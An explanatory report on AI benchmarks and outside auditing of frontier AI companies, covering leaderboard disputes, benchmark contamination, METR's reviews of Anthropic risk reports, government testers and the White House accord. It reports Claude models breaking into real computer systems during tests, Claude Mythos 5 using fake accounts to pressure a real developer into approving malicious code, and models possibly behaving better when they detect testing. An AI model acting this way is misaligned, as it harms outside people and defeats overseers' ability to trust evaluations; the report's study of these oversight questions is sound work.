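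They also found that developers had unequal access to Arena's data. A single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3 per cent for a model from the start-up Reka. Each appearance gives the developer another real request to learn from. In an experiment, training a model mostly on Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena-style requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The training helped little on other tasks.

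LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use them. According to LMArena, Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often because visitors preferred to see them. Finally, it noted that a language model scores ArenaHard, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain with human voters.

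One disagreement was mostly about which models count as open. LMArena said 40.9 per cent of contests involved open models, which anyone can download, and objected that the study had reported 8.8 per cent. But the study's lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the other downloadable models brings its total to 38.6 per cent.

### How much luck adds to the best score

The main dispute was over how much private testing inflates a score. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions, and chance in the voting gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring version should land about 15 points above its true score.

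| Equally good versions tested | Average overstatement in the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The noise shrinks as votes accumulate. For evenly matched models, its standard deviation is roughly 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is about 10 points after 1,200 votes and 6 after 3,000. Testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes each would add about 14 points. LMArena's estimate of about 11 points, from its own simulation, is therefore plausible.

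Singh and colleagues' simulations gave much larger gains, but their paper reports them inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Even the smaller gain requires the versions' scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, far more than chance would normally produce after a thousand votes. The simulated versions must therefore have differed in quality as well as luck.

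LMArena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that gains from true quality should be separated from gains from luck, because helping a developer find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. If ten versions differ in true quality by a standard deviation of 10 points, and luck adds variation of the same size, the winner will score about 22 points above the average version. Half of that gain comes from true quality, which here means only how much Arena's voters like the version. A developer that tests only one version misses this half as well as the half that comes from luck.

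LMArena also dismissed the experiment with identical copies because the two scores were within each other's margins of error. They were, and a gap of 17 points or more would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who is allowed to publish only the higher score benefits from such chance differences.

An overstatement of 15 points does little harm to someone choosing a model, because it only makes an evenly matched model look as if it has a 52 per cent chance of winning. It can matter a great deal to a developer that wants to announce first place. Arena has since begun to show a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst positions that the margins of error allow.

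### Which rules changed

Singh and colleagues proposed five reforms. The table compares them with the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated on 30 April 2026.

| Proposed reform | Arena's rule in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those from private tests | Only the developer receives private results, and it can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, if Arena has capacity |
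| Retire equal shares of open and closed models | No quota |
| Show under-tested models more often | Usually equal chances, with adjustments that can favour new and leading models |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena has adopted a partial remedy for lucky scores: if a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. Suppose the winner of ten private tests has 1,200 votes and a score that luck has raised by 15 points. If Arena adds 2,000 new votes to the old ones, the overstatement shrinks to about 6 points. If Arena counted only the new votes, the average overstatement would be zero, and nobody would need to publish the failed versions.

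Another rule covers developers that submit one model and sell another. According to Surge AI, Meta had tuned a version of Llama 4 Maverick to win votes, and when someone asked it the time, it replied with bullet points and emojis but no answer. A developer that wants an early ranking must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. Arena removes a model from the ranking if it finds that the released version is different.

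### Customers on the leaderboard

Technology companies supported Arena long before it charged them. Its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), lists Google, Microsoft and the investment firm a16z among the project's supporters. The organisers turned the project into a company in April 2025 and raised $100 million the next month.

In September 2025 Arena began selling detailed analyses of how models perform with its users. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew's *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and $100 million by June 2026, as The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports. In October investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, nearly twice its January valuation, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million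 Series B* (2026).

Arena is closer to an auditor that also sells consulting to the firms it audits than to a seller-pays certifier, because developers don't pay for a rank. It could lose a large customer by ranking its model low, although nobody has published evidence that paying improves a model's rank. Arena has some protection because its only crowdsourced competitor, Yupp, shut down in March 2026, so a developer that left would give up publicity it couldn't easily get elsewhere.

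The criticism didn't drive customers away. But the developers who pay Arena may be paying for user feedback to improve their models, whatever they think of the ranking. Their spending is therefore weak evidence that the ranking is accurate, or that companies choosing a chatbot trust it.

### The maths test OpenAI paid for

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI built with more than 70 mathematicians. OpenAI paid for it and owns 300 of the questions. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI has the solutions to all but 50 of these. Epoch AI withheld those 50 solutions so that it could test independently whether a model had learned the answers.

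The paper introducing FrontierMath came out in November 2024 but did not mention OpenAI's support until a version dated 20 December, according to bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum. Many people learned of the support from an online post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied that its contract had limited what it could say, but accepted that it should have insisted on telling the mathematicians who wrote the problems about OpenAI's involvement. It also said that OpenAI had agreed, though only verbally, not to train on the problems.

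*Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts how the controversy cast doubt on a high score for OpenAI's o3 model. The withheld set could have helped resolve that doubt, but Epoch hadn't finished it. The economist Paul Romer complained in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that the public statements about it were muddled. Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems.

OpenAI's competitors went on using the benchmark. In a test reported in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch staff typed the problems into Google's system themselves, so its developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48, a record at the time. Google set no limit on how much computing the system could use, so the score isn't directly comparable with earlier ones.

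### The coding test OpenAI retired

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software. A model has to write a fix for each bug without seeing the tests used to check it. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each candidate problem. Developers widely quoted their models' scores.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers had re-examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, and 59.4 per cent of the problems were seriously flawed. Some tests required specific function names that were not in the instructions, while others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

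That makes about 82 bad problems in the full set of 500. If only models that had already seen the solutions could pass those, any other model could score at most 84 per cent. The record was then 80.9 per cent, so further gains would increasingly have depended on having seen the solutions. The models tested, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could all reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts.

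OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models were passing 80.3 per cent of the public tasks, so they must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass them, which is a false pass in the usual sense.

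These audits check the certifier, and AI is making them cheaper. Software agents confirmed 200 broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, while engineers reviewing the same suspect tasks counted 249. In October, Epoch AI, which now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", announced its own benchmark audit programme in Stewart's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Arena and FrontierMath lost some credibility but kept their users, while SWE-bench Verified lost its main backer, OpenAI. OpenAI could abandon the test without losing much because it earns its money from models. Arena would have much more to lose by announcing that its ranking had stopped working.

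The evidence for keeping test problems secret is fairly strong, because models had memorised parts of a public test. OpenAI also found less memorisation with SWE-Bench Pro. But secrecy doesn't fix a badly written test, and it makes outside audits harder.

Arena hasn't tried publishing every submission, so the case for doing so rests mainly on arithmetic. Readers who knew that a score was the best of 27 could allow for luck. Scoring released models only on fresh votes would remove the same bias and let developers keep failed experiments private. It wouldn't stop them from tailoring models to Arena's voters.

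Disclosing funders has the least evidence behind it. Someone who knows that OpenAI holds most of FrontierMath's answers can be wary of OpenAI's score, but can't tell how much to subtract. Testing the model on the 50 withheld problems would give a rough estimate. A model that can solve a quarter of such problems would usually score between 19 and 31 per cent, so the test would reveal a large advantage from seeing the answers but could miss a small one.

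## Outside auditors of frontier AI companies

Arena's voters and Epoch AI's staff can judge a model by its answers, but they can't see how closely its developer monitors it or what it does on the developer's own computers. Even large customers can't judge these things, and an outsider can examine them only if the company opens its records. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, have started to give some reviewers access, but the companies mostly decide who gets it and what the reviewers may publish.

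### METR's review of a low-risk claim

In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the dangers of its models. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. It had rated that risk as very low in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

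Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with several arguments. It says the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe misalignment Anthropic doesn't know about is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour everywhere. It adds that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would be likely to prevent a catastrophe in most of the cases it considers.

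METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American non-profit, reviewed this section in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

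An example with made-up numbers shows why the reason for a low risk rating matters. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of being badly misaligned. If it is, it has a one in 1,000 chance of being capable of a catastrophe, and the safeguards then fail half the time. The overall risk is one in 20,000. If the next model is equally likely to be misaligned but has an even chance of being capable enough, the risk rises to one in 40. A low rating that depends on limited abilities may therefore be out of date once the company trains a better model.

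METR read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's assessment was useful to readers because they could not have learned this from the published report.

The review was still limited. Jurkovic and colleagues called their work relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's report, so they could find gaps in its argument but couldn't check its account against the original records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. One unused veto offers little reassurance, though, because readers would probably never hear about a review that a company had blocked.

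### More access and more redactions

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, and it published two more assessments two weeks later. The table compares its three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports. Automated research and development (R&D) means AI doing research with little human help, which could make AI progress too fast for people to control.

| Review | What METR used | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's main reservation |
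|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated R&D | The report and some non-public material | Agreed that risk was very low | The report's evidence did not establish this |
| 20 October, misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed that risk was low | The methods might miss a higher risk |
| 5 November, automated R&D | The private report and extensive internal data | Agreed that risk was low | Models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

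In the May review, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence. The sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

The November work went much deeper. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic gave METR a private version of its report and extensive internal data. But in a companion piece, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

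The review based on one document had no redactions, but readers could not check much of the reasoning in the review based on extensive access. METR could at least tell them that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether the review's findings depended on it. Readers still had to trust METR's judgement of that evidence, which researchers at both METR and Anthropic found hard to interpret.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued in September that published evidence lets outside scientists judge the evaluators as well as the company (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). A company can more easily get away with hiring a friendly evaluator if that evaluator publishes only its verdict.

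### METR's money and its place inside Anthropic

METR relies on donations and takes no cash from AI companies for its work, but it accepts free use of their models for research, which can be worth a lot of money. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects to this free access and to several other ties. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

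Some of METR's funding also has links to Anthropic. According to SE Gyges, METR recently received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic. These connections would worry anyone choosing a financial auditor. However, SE Gyges doesn't identify a METR finding that the connections distorted, and METR's published criticisms suggest that they haven't stopped it from finding fault.

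On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Under the announced terms, Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. For the November assessment, Anthropic had a wider right to redact any non-public information.

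Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but bank examiners have authority that METR lacks. A bank can't remove its examiners, while Anthropic could end METR's access, as SE Gyges points out. METR also has only about 35 employees, and placing six at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36.

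Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but in December 2025 it announced a partnership to train about 30,000 of its staff to use Claude. A damaging finding about Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

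### What criticism cost the reviewers

METR does not appear to have suffered for its criticism. It published its harsh review in May, and in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named METR as an example of the kind of team that AI companies should let in. The relationship also continued after the October review.

This is weak evidence that Anthropic would tolerate anything METR might find. The company was under public pressure after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions, so dismissing a critic would have looked bad. METR also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in all three reviews. METR's suggestion that some models had crossed an early warning threshold was more uncomfortable, but nobody has yet seen how Anthropic responds when METR concludes that a model is too dangerous to use.

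METR could lose the access it needs for its work, though it doesn't stand to lose fees. Other companies' cooperation gives it some protection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might act against them.

Preparing for an outside review can expose mistakes before the reviewer begins. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and reported three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. While assembling records for METR in August, the company found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.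 Its staff might eventually have found the fourth incident without the review, but it had gone unnoticed for seven months.

### Government testers in Britain and the United States

Britain's AI Security Institute tests models at public expense. Companies cooperate voluntarily, so it too could lose access, but it doesn't need their money. On 4 August 2026 it published a report on alarming behaviour by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

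According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the UK AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual safeguards against hacking turned off. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

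The report was also awkward for the institute, which had deliberately connected the test to the internet, as was its standard practice at the time. It has since stopped doing this. A tester that needed to win clients might have been more reluctant to publish that its own test had harmed outsiders.

The institute continued to deal with Anthropic after publishing the report. In October the two published separate analyses on the same day. Both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Training might have improved the models, or the models might have detected that they were being tested. In the second case, a good result would reveal little about how a model behaves in ordinary use.

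The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the centre had found two new security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with another known technique could have controlled computers the agent was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

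Public funding removes the need to please a paying client, but governments have interests of their own. The American centre's official duties include guarding against foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American technology. When it evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, it found them less capable and less secure than American ones. That finding may well be right, but a reader would trust it more if a body from a third country reproduced it.

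### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a voluntary four-point plan, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised to monitor their models' risks and to bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether their controls work. Internal teams are to deal with any problems found, and an independent committee of each company's board is to oversee the response.

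The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and set five. The commitments below come from the White House statement, as Stan (2026) reported it in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
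| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping to the accord | January 2027 |

Each company hires its own auditor, so the accord creates a seller-pays market unless the auditor works without a fee, as METR does. The accord doesn't say how much auditors should earn or when they must finish. The auditor is due to start a month before the standards for internal controls take effect, so a company could write its standards after seeing what its auditor is likely to find.

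The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because the companies will only "aim" to hold one, in the White House's words (quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The accord sets no penalty for missing any of these dates. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) notes that it isn't legally binding and names no auditors. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had complied might face a deception claim, but the claim would punish the false statement, not the missing audit.

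Public attention still gives the companies some reason to comply. Six rivals have promised the same thing by the same day, so a company without an auditor in January would stand out. This puts much more pressure on companies to hire an auditor, which outsiders can observe, than to give the auditor full access.

Two audit firms complained about these gaps in November. One was Schellman, which sells AI audits. Its chief executive, Avani Desai (2026), objects in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest. For example, an auditor might approve controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Two companies could then meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

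Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN also argued, in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), that a credible audit market protects the public and stops careless competitors from undercutting auditors who do the work properly. Both firms would benefit from rules that favour established auditors, but their complaint can be checked against the published commitments, which plainly lack these definitions. Wheeler's Brookings Institution article, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), likewise concludes that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

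### What the law requires

American state law mostly requires companies to disclose outside assessments rather than commission them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them. When they release a new model, they must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they could comply by reporting that they hadn't used any.

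An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required an annual independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. The 2026 law does forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. If a company misleads its auditor, its employees may be better placed than the auditor to notice.

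New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, but it doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Congress could override both states' laws. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced significant parts of state law, so a company that auditors would examine has been helping to shape the rules.

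The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which also calls for qualified independent evaluators to test the models. The code allows exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer searched early for a qualified evaluator but failed to appoint one. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed its safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

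Under the code, the developer still picks its evaluator. But the European Commission can also examine a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer that refuses up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A stronger legal requirement for audits would create more work for auditors without necessarily making them more accurate. Bank rules similarly created demand for AAA ratings, even from buyers who doubted the ratings.

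### Grades, licences and assigned auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed grading audits. Their four "AI Assurance Levels" range from audits of particular systems over a limited period to continuous checking designed to withstand deliberate deception by the company. They consider the first level roughly the best of current practice and the second a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The grades would let a reader tell a review of one document from an investigation lasting months, even though both might conclude that the risk is low.

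The main objection is that buyers may read the level as a measure of how safe the company is, when it describes how thorough the audit was. A thorough audit could find terrible practices. Cotra sees a more basic difficulty. She thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly, and no settled method exists for measuring the risk. She would rather see third parties investigate open questions and publish what they learn. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) also reports widespread questions about the state of the science and the field's independence.

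Accreditation would address auditors' competence by having a public or professional body license them, inspect their work and remove those who did it badly. Desai supports minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent quality reviews. But nobody yet knows which qualifications best predict whether an auditor will find a dangerous flaw. Requiring accounting experience could exclude groups such as METR, while requiring AI research experience could exclude firms that know how to examine internal controls. An official list can also protect the firms already on it from competition, as it did with credit rating agencies.

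Early versions of such a standard exist for ordinary business software. Desai describes a joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC, a company that certifies and insures AI agents. The offering combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of the agents. Frequent retesting helps because models change quickly, but tests of a customer-service agent won't show whether a developer can control its most powerful unreleased model.

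Another proposal is to stop companies from choosing their auditors, as Gujarat did with its factories. But few people are qualified, and moving an auditor from one AI company to a competitor could put trade secrets at risk. Longer assignments would make such moves rarer, but would also bring auditor and client closer.

Pooled fees would separate the auditor's income from any one client. Suppose the accord's six signatories each paid $10 million a year into a common fund. At $500,000 per assessor, including computing and overheads, the fund could pay for 120 assessors, more than three times METR's staff. But a company could stop paying after a damaging report if contributions are voluntary, and the companies may jointly favour lenient assessors if they appoint the fund's managers.

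### Insurance and liability

An insurer that covers harm from an AI system loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to examine the system carefully or to hire someone who will. This could work well for frequent, limited losses, such as those from an AI agent that wrongly issues refunds, because insurers can compare claims across many customers and adjust their prices. For catastrophes, they have almost no past claims to learn from, and one disaster could cost more than they can pay. An insurer that expects a disaster to bankrupt it gains little by making that disaster less likely.

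Liability could fall on the auditor, the developer or both. Making auditors pay for negligent reports would give them a stronger incentive to be careful, but they might refuse to work for frontier companies. Credit rating agencies reacted similarly in 2010, withdrawing permission to quote their ratings when Congress made them liable. A cap on damages could persuade auditors to stay, though it would also weaken their incentive to be careful.

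The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts make AI developers pay extra damages for smaller harms that could easily have been disasters. Developers would then pay something for risks whose worst outcomes they could never afford to compensate, and might want an honest audit to help them avoid those risks. But a court would have to estimate how close the incident came to a disaster, and experts disagree widely about that.

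### When an auditor would hide a serious flaw

In Strausz's model, a certifier weighs the gain from cheating against the future business it could lose. In AI auditing, the likely gain is keeping an important client rather than taking a bribe.

Suppose an auditor has four AI developers as clients and makes $2 million a year from each. At a discount rate of 20 per cent, each client's future business is worth $10 million today. The auditor finds a serious flaw at one client, which will leave if the auditor reports it. Reporting the flaw would therefore cost the auditor $10 million. The auditor loses nothing by hiding the flaw unless someone exposes the cover-up, in which case all four clients leave.

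| Situation | Lowest chance of exposure at which honesty pays |
|---|---|
| Four clients, immediate exposure | 25% |
| Four clients, exposure after three years | 43% |
| Twenty clients, exposure after three years | 9% |
| Four clients, exposure after three years, plus a $30 million penalty | 25% |
| The client can't dismiss the auditor | 0% |

The example covers only the fear of losing a client. An auditor nobody can fire might still take a bribe or skip tests to save money.

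AI audits resemble the table's second row. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and their audits could bring in large fees. An auditor with many clients in other industries has more to lose if those clients would also leave after a scandal, which favours large accounting firms. But Anthropic took seven months to find the fourth break-in among its own records, and ai.rud.is reports that a gap in one of the company's safety filters went unnoticed for eleven months. An outsider might never discover that an auditor had left such a problem out of a report.

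The proposals affect different parts of this calculation. Assigning auditors and pooling their fees reduce what an auditor loses by reporting a flaw. The threat of a fine or a lost licence increases what the auditor loses if a false report is exposed. California's whistleblower protection makes exposure more likely, as would letting a second reviewer examine the same evidence. Assurance levels barely change the auditor's incentives, but a false report from a brief audit would be worth less to the company if buyers knew how little the auditor had seen.

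The accord mainly gives auditors more paying clients. If several of the six companies hire the same auditor, that auditor will have more to lose from a scandal, but each company will still choose its auditor and can replace it. The December commitments don't provide for anyone to repeat an audit, so they do little to raise the chance that a bad audit is exposed.

METR fears losing access rather than fees. Pooling fees would not reduce that fear, but a legal right of entry would, especially if the company couldn't choose which records to show. Such a right would also help a completely honest auditor, who can easily approve a dangerous company after seeing only the records it selected.

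Redactions make other experts less likely to notice a mistake in the published reasoning. Anthropic has a legitimate reason to keep some research from its competitors, but a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules could examine the unredacted evidence and publish only whether it agreed with METR. This would test METR's judgement without revealing Anthropic's secrets.
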